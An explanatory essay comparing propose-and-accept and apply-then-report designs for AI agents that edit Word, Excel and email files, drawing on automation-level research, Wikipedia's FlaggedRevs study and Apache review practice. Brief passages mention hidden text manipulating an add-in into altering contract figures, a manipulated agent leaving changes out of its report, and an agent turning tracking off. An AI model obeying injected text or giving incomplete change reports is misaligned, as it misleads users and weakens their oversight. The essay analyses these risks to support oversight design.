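# AI edits in office software: approving changes before they are made or reviewing them afterwards

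## Two ways an AI edit reaches a document

In office software, an AI agent is a program built on a language model that opens and changes files itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text for the user to copy. Word processors, spreadsheets and mail programs now include such agents, and their designers commonly choose between two ways for an agent's edits to become part of the user's file. In a propose-and-accept design, the user can see the edits, but they take effect only when the user approves them. In an apply-then-report design, the edits take effect at once, and the user learns afterwards what changed, usually from a short summary that the agent writes, called the change report.

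Most people know both arrangements from working with other people. An editor proposes changes by returning a manuscript with corrections marked for the author, while an assistant who fixes the typos in a letter and mentions it later is applying changes and reporting them. The choice matters more with AI agents, mainly because a single instruction can start edits in several files faster than anyone could follow.

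### The price-change example

Suppose a small cleaning company is renewing a client's contract. The manager has a proposal in a word processor, a workbook that calculates the fee, and an unsent covering email. The client now pays £50,000 a year. All three files mention a price rise of 3%, which makes the new fee £51,500. The manager decides on 4% instead and gives the agent one instruction, to change the price rise from 3% to 4% in all three files.

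Doing this properly takes four edits. In the proposal, the rate becomes 4% and the fee becomes £52,000. In the workbook, only the cell holding the rate needs changing, because a formula calculates the fee from it. In the email, the rate changes.

But the proposal also offers a 3% discount to clients who pay within ten days, and the manager did not mean that figure. Suppose the agent changes it to 4% along with the rest. One of its five edits is now wrong, and the mistake is easy to overlook. A client who paid early would have paid £49,955 under the old terms but would pay £49,920 under the new ones, so the mistake more than cancels the extra percentage point.

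### Propose-and-accept: drafted, pending, accepted or rejected

Under propose-and-accept, each of the five edits starts as a draft. The agent has found a passage and written a replacement, but the manager has not yet seen it. The edit becomes pending when the program shows it to her. She then accepts or rejects it, and only accepted edits become part of the agreed text.

In the proposal, pending edits would normally be tracked changes, the word-processor feature that records insertions and deletions instead of overwriting the old text. The old "3%" stays on the page with a line through it, the new "4%" appears next to it in colour, and the program stores who made the change and when. Accepting the change removes the old text and turns the new text into ordinary text, while rejecting it removes the new text and restores the old. People have long used the feature on each other's drafts, and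 an agent can use it too. As of October 2026, Anthropic's Word add-in offers a tracked changes mode that puts its model's edits in Word's own review pane.

Pending edits fit less naturally in a workbook because a cell displays only one value at a time. The agent has to show the old and new values together somewhere else, such as a panel beside the grid. The formula keeps using 3% until the manager approves the new rate.

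The manager can now accept four edits and reject the one to the discount. She can also correct an edit before she accepts it. I think the main benefit of the pending state is that she can decide on each edit separately while the old wording is still in front of her.

A pending edit is not part of the agreed text, but it may already be in the file. A tracked insertion, for example, is visible to anyone who opens the document. Word also has a view that hides the marks and shows the text as if someone had accepted every change. If a colleague sends the proposal while the change is still pending, the client receives a document containing both 3% and 4%.

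### Apply-then-report: applied, reported, then kept, undone or restored

Under apply-then-report, the agent writes its five edits straight into the files. The proposal now reads 4% throughout. The workbook recalculates at once, and a colleague who has it open sees the fee jump to £52,000. For now, the files contain an error that nobody knows about.

The manager then gets the change report, which might read, "Changed the price rise from 3% to 4% in the proposal, workbook and email, and updated the fee to £52,000." This is accurate but leaves out the discount, so she would need to open the proposal to find the mistake. A report that listed all five edits, with the old and new value of each, would have given her much the same information as a set of pending edits. The wording of the report therefore matters a great deal in this design, whereas under propose-and-accept a poor summary does less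 harm because she can see the edits themselves.

After the report, the manager may keep the applied edit, either because she has checked it or because she never looked at it. She may also undo it or restore an earlier version of the file.

The program keeps a list of recent actions, and each undo reverses the latest one. If the manager has typed a new paragraph since the agent finished, she has to undo that paragraph before she can undo the agent's edits. The list usually disappears when she closes the file.

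Version history works on whole files. The program or its storage service keeps earlier saved copies, and a version restore replaces the current file with one of them. If she restores the version from before the agent's edits, the discount goes back to 3%, but she also loses the price rise, because the older copy contains both old figures. For a change this small, she would probably just type a 3 over the 4. None of these remedies helps once the proposal has gone to the client.

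A single setting can determine which design a user gets. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* changes the document directly, and the user can reverse the edits with undo or by restoring an earlier version. But if the user has switched on Track Changes, the agent's edits appear as tracked changes.

### When the user does nothing

The designs differ most sharply when the user never responds, because a pending edit needs someone's approval to take effect, while an applied edit remains unless someone reverses it. Suppose the manager types her instruction and forgets about it, and a colleague sends the client the agreed text the next morning. Under propose-and-accept, the client receives the old terms, a 3% rise and a 3% discount. Under apply-then-report, the client receives a 4% rise and a 4% discount.

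If the manager does nothing, propose-and-accept keeps out the four correct edits along with the wrong one, so it is not necessarily the safe default. The manager wanted an early-paying client to pay £50,440 (£52,000 less 3%). With the edits still pending, the client pays £49,955, leaving the company £485 short, and this would happen even if the agent had made no mistake. With the edits applied, the client pays £49,920, leaving the company £520 short, but that whole loss comes from the agent's error.

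When the user doesn't respond, propose-and-accept always costs the company money through delay, while apply-then-report costs it money only if the edit contains a mistake. The two losses are nearly equal here only because of the figures I chose. If the stray edit had changed the bank account number on the proposal, the mistake would have cost far more than the delay. If the edit had been a spelling correction, hardly anyone would care about either loss.

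The default also applies to each edit separately. A manager who accepts the changes to the proposal but never reviews the email changes ends up with a 4% price rise in the proposal and 3% in the email. Under apply-then-report, both files would at least give the same figure.

### Levels of automation

Engineers faced this choice decades before office agents existed. The best-known vocabulary for it goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory on remotely controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation because people at the time tended to think a system was either automated or not.

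The wording used today mostly comes from a restatement that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which differs slightly from the original 1978 scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces an adapted version of the restated levels, in which the computer offers no help at level 1. In the 1978 scale, as the same paper describes it, the human at the lowest levels does the work up to the point where the computer takes over to carry out the decision. The difference matters little for office agents, whose designs fall in the middle of the scale.

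At levels 2 and 3 of the restated scale, the computer offers a full set of options or a short list. At level 9 it informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. The levels between look like this when the manager's price change is the task:

| Level | What the computer does | The price change if the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The agent has shown her the new wording in a chat window; the file stays at 3% |
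| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the human approves | The edit stays pending; the agreed text stays at 3% |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then executes | After the time runs out, the file changes to 4% |
| 7 | Executes, then necessarily informs the human | The file changes to 4% and she gets a report |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the human only if asked | The file changes to 4% and she hears of it only if she asks |

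Propose-and-accept is level 5 and apply-then-report is level 7. If the user doesn't respond, the change is not made at level 5 or below, but it is made from level 6 onwards. A user who is away from her desk therefore gets the same result at level 6 as at level 7, although level 6 is easy to mistake for a form of approval because the user hears about the edit before it happens.

The word "necessarily" in level 7 means that the system must report every edit. In the example, the change report covered four edits but left out the fifth, the discount, so the manager did not learn of it. The design worked at level 7 for the four reported edits. For the discount, it was closer to level 9, because what the manager learned depended on what the agent had put in its summary. A designer therefore cannot secure level 7 merely by having the agent write a summary at the end.

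Both designs also appear in research on other interactive software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applies the scale to programs in which a person and a computer explore data on screen together. The systems it covers used only five of the ten levels. In one system, the program carries out a proposed action after the user clicks an accept button. At the highest of the five levels, the program acts by itself and informs the user. Systems that choose and carry out actions on their own were less explored in that literature.

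Aviation calls these two approaches management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot agrees. Under management by exception, it acts by itself, and the pilot steps in only to stop or change something. Modern airliners use both. On many aircraft, when the crew changes the route in the flight computer, the new route takes effect only after a pilot presses a key to execute it. The same computer tunes the navigation radios on its own, and the crew intervenes if it wants a different station. Propose-and-accept is management by consent. Apply-then-report matches management by exception more loosely, because a pilot can interrupt the automation while it works, whereas a user may open the change report hours after the agent has finished.

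These labels don't establish which design is better. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the use of such levels for self-driving cars, quote Sheridan's later remark that the scale was never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "widely cited, but mind-limiting" because its single dimension assumes that a person must lose control as the computer does more. The paper instead puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a design can be high on both. This framework fits office agents rather well. An agent that finds every mention of the price, rewrites the sentences and leaves the changes pending has done nearly all the work but made none of the final decisions. An agent that applies its edits, reports them completely and makes them easy to undo might also leave the user with a good deal of control,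 though she would exercise it only after the document had changed.

The 2000 restatement split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. In the price example, the agent acquires information by searching the files for "3%", analyses it by separating the figures that belong to the price rise from those that do not, chooses an action by composing the new wording, and executes it by writing that wording into the file. Both designs give the first three stages to the agent and differ only in the fourth. The agent mistook the discount for the price rise at the second stage, so it would make that mistake under either design. Waiting for approval helps only if the manager notices the mistake among the five edits in front of her.

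## The case for keeping edits pending until approved

Supporters of propose-and-accept can reply that the manager is most likely to notice the discount when the old figure is shown next to the new one, before the mistake has done any harm. Their case is strongest for documents that other people rely on, such as contracts and price lists, which are useful because everyone can treat the current wording as agreed. Lawyers negotiating a contract already mark their changes on the draft, and no change counts until the other side accepts it. On this view, an agent should have no more power over the agreed text than the opposing lawyer has. The agent's edits may be right far more often than the lawyer's, but if it makes them directly, the user has to search for the wrong ones in a text that nobody has agreed to.

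Keeping edits pending as tracked changes also means that Word, rather than the agent, lists what changed. An agent that misread the discount may misreport it too, but Word records each tracked change regardless of what the agent reports. This matters most when someone is trying to mislead the agent. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, the July 2026 documentation for the company's Word add-in, warns that text hidden in a downloaded template or another firm's draft can manipulate the add-in. Anthropic's testing found scenarios in which the add-in could be manipulated into altering contract terms or financial figures. A manipulated agent might well leave such a change out of its report, but Word would still mark it.

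Prior approval also makes someone accountable for the change, so if the client asks why the terms are different, the company can name the person who agreed to them. Software firms rely largely on this accountability to sell tracked changes to professionals. In *Copilot in Word*, Hendrich (2026) announced tracked changes for Microsoft's assistant as a tool for legal, finance and compliance work and promised edits that are "transparent, auditable, and granular".

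This argument assumes that people read edits before approving them, and the evidence on whether they do, discussed in a later section, is not encouraging. The argument also depends on what the software does with a pending edit.

### How Word holds a pending edit

A modern Word file is a compressed folder of text files in which labels mark the role of each passage. When someone deletes text with Track Changes on, Word keeps the text in the file and puts a deletion label around it. New text gets an insertion label. The labels also hold the author and date of each change. When the user accepts or rejects a revision, Word removes the label and either keeps or removes the text inside it. Word needs no second copy of the original because rejecting every revision restores it.

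A replacement is normally two revisions, a deletion and an insertion, so the agent's three edits to the proposal (the rate, the fee and the discount) would reach the manager as six. If she accepts the insertion of "4%" but rejects the deletion of "3%", the sentence will contain both figures. She can avoid this by selecting the whole replacement and accepting both revisions together.

She can judge the agent's edits separately only if the agent makes them small enough. Suppose the proposal puts all three figures in one sentence: "The annual fee will rise by 3% to £51,500, less a 3% discount for payment within ten days." If the agent replaces only the figures, she can accept the first two and reject the last. If it deletes the sentence and inserts a new one, she gets a single edit containing both the right fee and the wrong discount. She would have to accept it and correct the discount by hand,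 and she might not notice the error in a sentence marked entirely as new. The "word-level precision" that Hendrich announced for Copilot addresses this problem.

Judging edits separately can also introduce errors. Word treats the new rate and the new fee as unrelated revisions, so the manager can accept one and reject the other, which would leave a proposal with mismatched figures, such as a rise of 4% to £51,500. Edits that depend on each other need to be accepted or rejected together, but Word's review pane does not group them.

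The record of consent is weaker than the sales language suggests. When the manager accepts a revision, Word discards its label, including the author's name and the date. The finished proposal does not show the agent's part in it or who approved the change. An earlier saved version may still contain the marked-up text, but a company that wants to name the person who approved each change has to keep that version or log approvals elsewhere. Anthropic's add-in does not solve this by itself, because Anthropic leaves the add-in's activity out of the audit logs it provides to business customers.

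### Tracked changes in Claude for Word and Copilot

Claude for Word, Anthropic's add-in, closely fits the propose-and-accept pattern when the user turns on tracked changes mode, which records the model's edits as ordinary Word revisions. In April 2026, when the add-in was in beta, Anthropic called this "suggested edits mode" and pointed to the "clear audit trail" it left. By July, the documentation used only the name "tracked changes mode".

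The add-in can also work through the comments in a document, editing the passage each one refers to and replying with a note on what it did. With tracked changes on, a reviewer has the request, the edit and an explanation in one place. Anthropic still advises against sending documents to clients or opposing parties without human review.

Microsoft's position on Copilot is harder to establish, because its own pages are inconsistent. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026) described direct editing as Copilot's default. In April, Hendrich announced a preview on Windows in which users could turn on Track Changes from Copilot. In a notice to administrators on 8 June, Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release on Windows and Mac for early June to early July. One of its sample prompts begins with an instruction to turn on Track Changes.

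Yet in September 2026, Microsoft's support page for *Edit with Copilot in Word* still listed as a limitation that Copilot cannot turn Track Changes on or off. The page also said that Copilot cannot add comments, although the June notice had announced both capabilities. These contradictions suggest that Microsoft had not updated the list, although the new capabilities may also have reached some users later than planned. None of the pages contradicts the claim that Copilot's edits are tracked when Track Changes is on, so a user who wants pending edits can turn it on before giving the instruction.

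The disagreement matters for the argument about misled agents because tracked changes give independent evidence only if the agent cannot stop the tracking. An agent that can turn tracking on at the user's request may also be able to turn it off, and then Word's list of changes is only as reliable as the agent.

According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*, Copilot can also hold back an edit to a shared document by showing a preview in the chat pane and adding nothing to the document until the user approves. *Edit with Copilot in Word* describes this preview only for edits where Copilot uses Work IQ, the Microsoft system that draws on a user's emails, meetings and files. Whichever description is right, an edit held in the chat pane is outside the file, so a colleague who opens the document cannot see it or accidentally send it to the client, as they could with a tracked change. The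 drawbacks are that the user has to judge the new wording without seeing it in place, and colleagues cannot comment on it in the document.

When Track Changes is off, Copilot edits the document directly instead of leaving its changes pending. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Word* "highly" recommended that users review suggestions before accepting them, but direct editing has no step for accepting changes.

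### What a pending edit can be in a spreadsheet

In a workbook, the number that matters is often one that Excel calculates from the agent's edit, such as a fee based on a rate. A manager who sees only that the rate will change from 3% to 4% has to work out the new fee herself or approve the edit without knowing it.

Formulas make this worse. Suppose cell B1 holds the current fee of £50,000, B2 holds the 4% increase, and the agent writes a formula for the new fee. The correct formula, =B1*(1+B2), gives £52,000. If the agent leaves out the brackets and writes =B1*1+B2, Excel multiplies first and then adds 0.04, so the cell shows £50,000. The two formulas look much alike in a review panel, but anyone who knew the client's price was going up would see at once that £50,000 is wrong. A user can judge a pending edit to a document from its text, but to judge a pending formula they also need to see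 its result, which appears only when something runs the calculation.

One solution is to run the calculation on a hidden copy of the workbook and show the user which cells would change and what they would contain. This is the closest a spreadsheet can come to a tracked change, but unlike a tracked change in text, the preview can become outdated. If a colleague updates the current fee while the edit is waiting, approving the edit will produce a different result from the one shown.

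Excel's old Track Changes feature, which Microsoft has since removed from the standard menus, applied changes immediately. The cell showed the new value and every formula used it, while Excel kept the old value so that a reviewer could accept or reject the change later. The buttons had the same names as Word's, but unlike in Word, the new value stood if nobody reviewed the change.

As of October 2026, Microsoft's Copilot in Excel also applies edits first. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, it opens in a mode that edits the workbook directly while the user watches. Most of the help with reviewing comes during or after the edit. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026) announced highlights on changed cells and green markers on the tabs of changed sheets, but both disappear when Copilot's turn ends. Microsoft's release notes of 4 November 2026 added links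 from Copilot's reply to the places it had changed. An Excel trainer's page, Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Got 3 Updates*, describes a preview before Copilot adds columns, formulas or formatting, but Microsoft's description of the editing mode does not mention one.

Excel's plan mode comes closer to prior approval. Copilot describes how it will do the task, and the user reviews and confirms the approach before anything changes. This plan approval covers only a description of the work, so it can miss the kind of mistake the manager needs to catch. She would have approved a plan to change the price rise from 3% to 4% in all three files, since she asked for that, but the agent could still have changed the discount as well.

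Google's products show the same split between text and numbers. Google Docs has a suggesting mode that works much like tracked changes, but Google Sheets has long lacked an equivalent for cells, so people who want to propose a new figure usually leave a comment beside the old one.

### Wikipedia's experiment with held edits

The closest thing to a large test of prior approval comes from Wikipedia. On most of its language editions, anyone can change an article, the change appears at once, and volunteers reverse bad changes afterwards. Some editions have switched to requiring approval for some edits before they appear, using FlaggedRevs, a software extension that sorts editors into trusted and untrusted groups. Edits by trusted editors still appear immediately. Edits by people without accounts, or with new ones, wait in a queue while readers still see the last approved version. Volunteers with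 review rights then publish the edit, correct it before publishing, or reverse it. German Wikipedia promotes an editor to the trusted group after at least 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied what happened when editions turned the system on. Of the 24 that had done so, 17 had enough data to analyze, including the German, Russian, Polish, Arabic and Indonesian editions. The researchers counted each edition's monthly edits to articles for the 12 months before and the 12 months after the switch.

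Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before a change and another to the months after. The model has this form:

Y = β₀ + β_w (wiki × time) + β₁ (on) + β₂ (on × time) + ε

Y is the monthly count, "on" is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, and β_w gives each edition its own trend. The coefficient β₁ measures the sudden change at the switch, and β₂ measures whether the trend became steeper or flatter afterwards. The editions adopted the system at different times, so an outside event is unlikely to explain a drop that coincides with the switch across editions. There was no comparison group of editions without the system.

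The main outcome was the number of bad edits visible to readers. Tran and colleagues counted an edit as bad if someone later reversed it. The table gives the immediate change at the switch, in standard deviations of each edition's monthly counts.

| Editors | Reversed edits that readers could see | All reversed edits | All edits made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an account | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
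| New account, first edits | −1.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Returning, with an account | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

Visible bad edits from the two untrusted groups, and from all editors combined, fell by far more than chance would explain. The drop among returning editors, most of whose work bypassed the queue, was not statistically significant. The trends after the switch did not change significantly either, so there was no sign that the benefit wore off within the year.

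A fall of 1.27 standard deviations is not necessarily a large percentage fall. If a monthly count is 100 for a year and then 20 for a year, the standard deviation over the two years is 40, so the drop of 80 is 2 standard deviations. If the count goes from 100 to 90, the standard deviation is 5, and the drop of 10 is also 2 standard deviations. If Tran and colleagues standardized over the whole two years, a value near 1.8 means that the switch accounted for most of the variation in the count. The number of bad edits kept from readers could have been large or small.

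Part of the drop in visible bad edits follows from the system's design, since an edit that reviewers reverse while it is waiting never becomes visible. Still, the drop required volunteers to review edits and reject those that others would have had to reverse later. The result supports the claim that prior approval keeps errors from becoming visible, but it does not show what share of bad edits reviewers catch. A wrongly approved edit counts as bad only if someone else later reversed it, and approval may have made other people less likely to check.

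Holding edits for approval did not make them better. The share of edits that were eventually reversed barely changed in any untrusted group. The total number of reversed edits fell clearly only among people without accounts, and that drop was not statistically significant after the study corrected for multiple tests. Some earlier writers had expected people to take more care if they knew a reviewer would check their edits. FlaggedRevs gave editors little to learn from, because it did not notify them when a reviewer approved or rejected their work.

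The side effects were smaller than critics of the system had feared. People without accounts made fewer edits after the switch, a fall of 0.63 standard deviations (p = 0.003). Tran and colleagues say this misses their corrected significance threshold, but it is below the 0.00625 they set, so the system does seem to have deterred these editors. People making their first edits from a new account showed no such fall. Data on almost two million newcomers also showed that the system made people slightly less likely to return within 60 days of their first session. For someone with an account whose first edit had not been published, the estimated chance of returning was about 67% before the switch and 2% lower after it. Some harm may have gone undetected, because the study could reliably detect only sudden changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

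Staffing was the harder problem. At the time of the study, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. Correcting a wrong date is worth much less if readers keep seeing the wrong date for another two weeks. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new editions from adopting FlaggedRevs because of technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain it. The time volunteers spent reviewing edits also made the system difficult for smaller editions to adopt.

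### How far the Wikipedia result carries over

The study provides the best field evidence for propose-and-accept, but an office differs from Wikipedia in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for it. The main drawback on Wikipedia was that some people stopped contributing when their edits did not appear immediately. An agent won't stop for that reason, but its users may give up if clearing the pending edits takes longer than doing the work themselves.

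The mistakes are also different. Untrusted Wikipedia editors produce a good deal of vandalism, and a reviewer can reject an insult in an article without knowing the subject. The agent's mistaken change to the discount is neat, plausible and similar to the four correct changes around it. Reviewers who catch most vandalism could still miss most errors of that kind. However, the manager knows her own contract, while a Wikipedia volunteer often knows little about the subject of the article they are reviewing.

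Wikipedia's reviewers were experienced volunteers who had earned their review rights and were judging strangers' work, whereas the manager is judging the result of her own instruction, probably in a hurry. She may also be the only reviewer, with nobody else to clear the queue if she doesn't get to it. In that respect a small company is more like Russian Wikipedia than German Wikipedia, and its pending edits could easily wait for days.

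FlaggedRevs also let trusted editors publish directly and required advance review only for edits by the people most likely to do damage. The study is therefore evidence for approving risky edits in advance, but not for making users approve every minor change an agent makes.

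## The case for applying edits first and reporting them

Supporters of applying edits first would treat an AI agent much as German Wikipedia treats its trusted editors, who publish directly and whose mistakes others correct later. They accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong, but argue that a user judges finished work better than a list of proposals. They also argue that if she can undo a mistake with a click or two, asking her to approve every edit beforehand isn't worth the interruption.

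### Judging the finished result

Suppose the manager asks the agent to cut her proposal from six pages to three. With tracked changes on, the deleted sentences stay on the page among the new ones, and the page breaks may be wrong because the file still holds both versions. Accepting or rejecting a hundred small revisions hardly helps her judge whether the short version reads well and includes everything the client needs. She could hide the marks and read the text as if she had accepted every change, but then she would be reading a finished draft, which apply-then-report would have given her anyway.

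The argument is stronger for spreadsheets and layouts. If the agent enters the fee formula directly in the workbook but leaves out its brackets, the manager sees the wrong fee in the cell and needs no separate preview. Overlapping chart labels and tables too wide for the page become visible only when the program draws the result.

Working directly in the file helps the agent too. If the manager wants a three-year fee forecast with a chart, the agent adds a column for the years, writes formulas that refer to it, and builds the chart from the results. Each step depends on the one before, so an agent that needs approval for the first cannot continue while she is at lunch. An agent that can write to the workbook can finish the forecast, read the calculated fees and correct an impossible one before she returns.

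A designer could get most of these benefits by extending the hidden-copy preview to the whole job, so that the manager sees the finished work and approves it before the original changes. This weakens the case for applying edits first considerably. But if colleagues keep editing the original in the meantime, someone has to merge the two versions. In a blog post on Copilot, Microsoft gave this as a reason for changing the file itself, so that teams can refine one version "instead of passing copies around".

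Finished work can also hide a mistake. "Less a 4% discount for payment within ten days" reads normally, so the manager can't tell from it that the figure used to be 3%. Looking at the result is a good way to find mistakes only when they make the result look wrong.

### Undo instead of confirmation

The argument against asking first is older than AI agents. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) reviews a book by Jef Raskin, who created Apple's Macintosh project. Raskin observed that people quickly get used to boxes that ask "Are you sure?" and click OK out of habit, even when the box warns that they are about to erase a disk.

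The reviewer had recently made a similar mistake. An hour into a board meeting, a colleague asked for a copy of the minutes, and the reviewer tried to send them between their handheld computers. The reviewer chose the delete command by accident, clicked OK in the confirmation box and lost the minutes. The box had appeared at the right moment with the right question, but the reviewer expected a question about sending and misread it as one.

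A confirmation protects the user only if it makes her think about her decision again, and Jef Raskin believed that designers could not guarantee this. In *The Humane Interface*, he called the thing a person is attending to at a given moment the locus of attention. Designers can keep confirming from becoming a habit by changing the required action each time, but the new action then becomes the user's locus of attention, and she may forget to ask whether her original decision was right.

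His son Aza Raskin, also an interface designer, turned this into a rule in his *A List Apart* article *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. His first example was the warning that appears when someone closes a program. After enough repetitions, people close the window and click OK as a single gesture, without stopping to think. Making the warning more prominent only makes them want to get rid of it sooner. The game *Guild Wars* went further and required players to type a character's name before deleting it. Raskin objected that players would concentrate on the typing, not on whether they wanted to lose the character.

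His solution was to carry out the action at once and make it reversible. Gmail deletes a message without asking, immediately offers to undo it, and keeps the message in the trash in case the user realises her mistake later. David Platt had made much the same argument to designers writing for Microsoft's developers in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, where he compared the confirmation box to the boy who cried wolf.

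Aza Raskin argued from examples and did not measure how much work people lost with and without undo. Still, it is hard to dispute his central point that a click made by habit takes time and protects nothing. A later section examines whether users approve an agent's edits by habit. If they do, propose-and-accept has the same weakness.

Users have more reason to read a pending edit than a confirmation box, however. The box usually just repeats a command the user has given, while the edit contains wording she has never seen. She may have less reason to read closely after dozens of similar edits.

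The other difficulty is that undo helps only someone who knows that something went wrong. In Aza Raskin's main example, the user makes the mistake herself and realises it a split second later. The manager has no such realisation when the agent changes the discount. Raskin came close to this problem when he complained that he had sometimes deleted the wrong event in Google Calendar and, with no undo, could not find out which one it was. Undo would have let him recover the event, but only because he already knew he had deleted something.

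The undo also has to be good. O'Reilly's *Let Users Undo Their Actions* advises covering as many actions as possible and letting people go back more than one step, because they stop trusting an undo that doesn't work. One of Aza Raskin's readers raised the harder case of several people editing the same text at once. If one person deletes a colleague's sentence and someone else then types in its place, it is unclear what undo should do or who should be able to use it. An agent that edits shared files will often run into this problem.

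### Copilot's move from suggesting to editing

On 22 April 2026 Microsoft made direct editing generally available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and made it the default for customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot or Microsoft 365 Premium subscription. In *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026), Sumit Chauhan, who leads the Microsoft team responsible for these programs, explained that the models were too weak to operate the programs when Copilot was first released, so it answered questions but did poorly when people asked it to change the file. Models had since become better at following instructions and at making edits in several steps.

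Chauhan also said the company had learned from customers that Copilot was most valuable when it did the work itself instead of suggesting steps. She listed control as a second lesson and called it "non-negotiable". In this design, people have control because they can review Copilot's changes after it makes them and keep the ones they want.

Microsoft published three measures of how use had changed over the previous month:

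| Program | Tries per user per week | Retention of new users | Rate of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | +52% | +11% | +21% |
| Excel | +67% | +50% | +65% |
| PowerPoint | +11% | +36% | +25% |

Excel gained most on all three measures, which fits the claim that people benefit from seeing formulas work. The PowerPoint result fits less well, because people used Copilot only slightly more there, even though slides also need to be seen whole.

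The figures are little help in judging whether editing first is better than asking first. Microsoft compared the new Copilot with one that could hardly edit, so the gains may come from better models or from having an agent that acts, and a version that left its edits pending might have gained as much. Microsoft also gave no starting values. If the 65% is a relative increase, thumbs-up ratings in Excel could have gone from 20 in every 100 to 33, or from 40 to 66. More tries per week might mean that people found more uses for Copilot, or that they had to repeat their requests. A manager who likes her new proposal may well click thumbs-up before anyone notices the discount.

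Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* is more sceptical about the same change. The menu in Copilot's side pane now defaults to "Allow editing", and a user who wants only advice can switch it to "Chat only". The pane lists each step as Copilot works. Office Watch thought that calling the editing reliable was an overstatement, and advised people to begin with easily checked tasks, such as reformatting a report, before trusting Copilot with a financial model.

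Chauhan's list of future work included making it easier to preview changes and to understand "what was changed and why". So Microsoft made direct editing the default, apart from the previews for some shared documents, while it was still working on the reports users need when edits are applied first.

### What a change report has to contain

An angry user of Quicken, a program for household accounts, wrote to the Salon reviewer after spending several hours trying to work out why a transaction had disappeared while his accounts still balanced. He had accidentally changed the year of a credit card charge from 1999 to 1909. The reviewer blamed the lack of an undo command, but undo would have been simple only while that change was the latest one. A list of recent changes with old and new values would have shown the user his mistake whenever he looked.

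In a correction to his book, Jef Raskin proposed that computers keep a "Message Log", a document that stores every message the system has shown so that people can read it later. A change report also needs to remain available, unlike Copilot's temporary highlights in Excel.

For the price change, the first part of a good report would be a list of what changed and where:

| Place | Before | After |
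|---|---|---|
| Proposal, price rise | 3% | 4% |
| Proposal, new fee | £51,500 | £52,000 |
| Proposal, early-payment discount | 3% | 4% |
| Workbook, price-rise cell | 3% | 4% |
| Workbook, new fee (recalculated) | £51,500 | £52,000 |
| Email, price rise | 3% | 4% |

Each line should link to the place it describes. The fifth line belongs in the list even though the agent never edited the cell it describes. In a large workbook, one edit can change thousands of cells, and the report then has to highlight the totals that people use.

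The report also has to cover anything the agent damaged or removed. Microsoft warns that when Copilot changes a paragraph in Word, a comment attached to that paragraph may disappear. If a colleague had written "check this with our accountant" beside the fee, an accurate report that listed only changes to the text could leave the manager unaware that the comment was gone.

The manager also needs to know what the agent left undone. Suppose the proposal includes a picture of the fee table, which the agent cannot edit. Unless the agent reports that the picture still shows £51,500, she will reasonably assume the job is finished and send the client a proposal with two different fees.

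Finally, the report should tell her how to reverse the edits, one at a time or all together, and what else she would lose if she did. A button beside the discount line that changes it back to 3% is much more useful to her than a link to yesterday's version of the file.

Reasons are worth including, though they are less reliable than the list. If the report gave "price rise" as the reason for changing the discount, the manager might see that the agent had misread the sentence. But the agent writes the reasons, and if it misunderstood the task, it may give a convincing explanation for the wrong edit.

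For the same reason, the agent should not be the only source of the list. The office program can save a copy of each file before the agent starts, compare it with the result, and list every difference. This provides an independent record, as tracked changes do in Word, and it would have shown the discount that the agent's summary left out. But the comparison covers only the files the program copied, so it will not show a message the agent sent or a calendar entry it changed.

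A complete report helps only if someone opens it. Microsoft's *Agent Mode in Word for Enhanced document editing* (2025) promised that users could review a summary of changes within the document, which at least puts the report where the manager is working. A designer could also show the report when the manager attaches the proposal to an email. But if she has to click a button to continue, the designer has brought back the confirmation box, and the manager will probably learn to click through it.

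### Apache's two orders of review

Software developers have long used both designs on each other's work. The best-studied case is the Apache web server, a free program that runs websites, whose developers "commit" changes to a shared store of code. Under review-then-commit, a change needs at least three votes in favour and no veto before anyone commits it. InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007) reproduces the project's definition of this rule. Under commit-then-review, developers commit changes when they like, and others can veto them afterwards.

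Apache conceded in its glossary that applying changes before review "may permit more bugs through", since nobody has to review them. According to InfoQ, companies tend to prefer reviewing first because they would rather lose a good change than let in a bad one.

A slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998* explains why the project wanted to commit changes before reviewing them. Reviewing first had broken up the main developers' time, and reviews did not happen when people were working. Developers would instead commit changes first where they expected agreement, then review them from the logs. The project calls this lazy consensus, which the Apache Software Foundation explains as "silence gives assent". Under the foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, any member of the committee that runs the project can veto a committed change, and the developer who made it must then remove it. Anyone who vetoes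 a change must give a technical reason.

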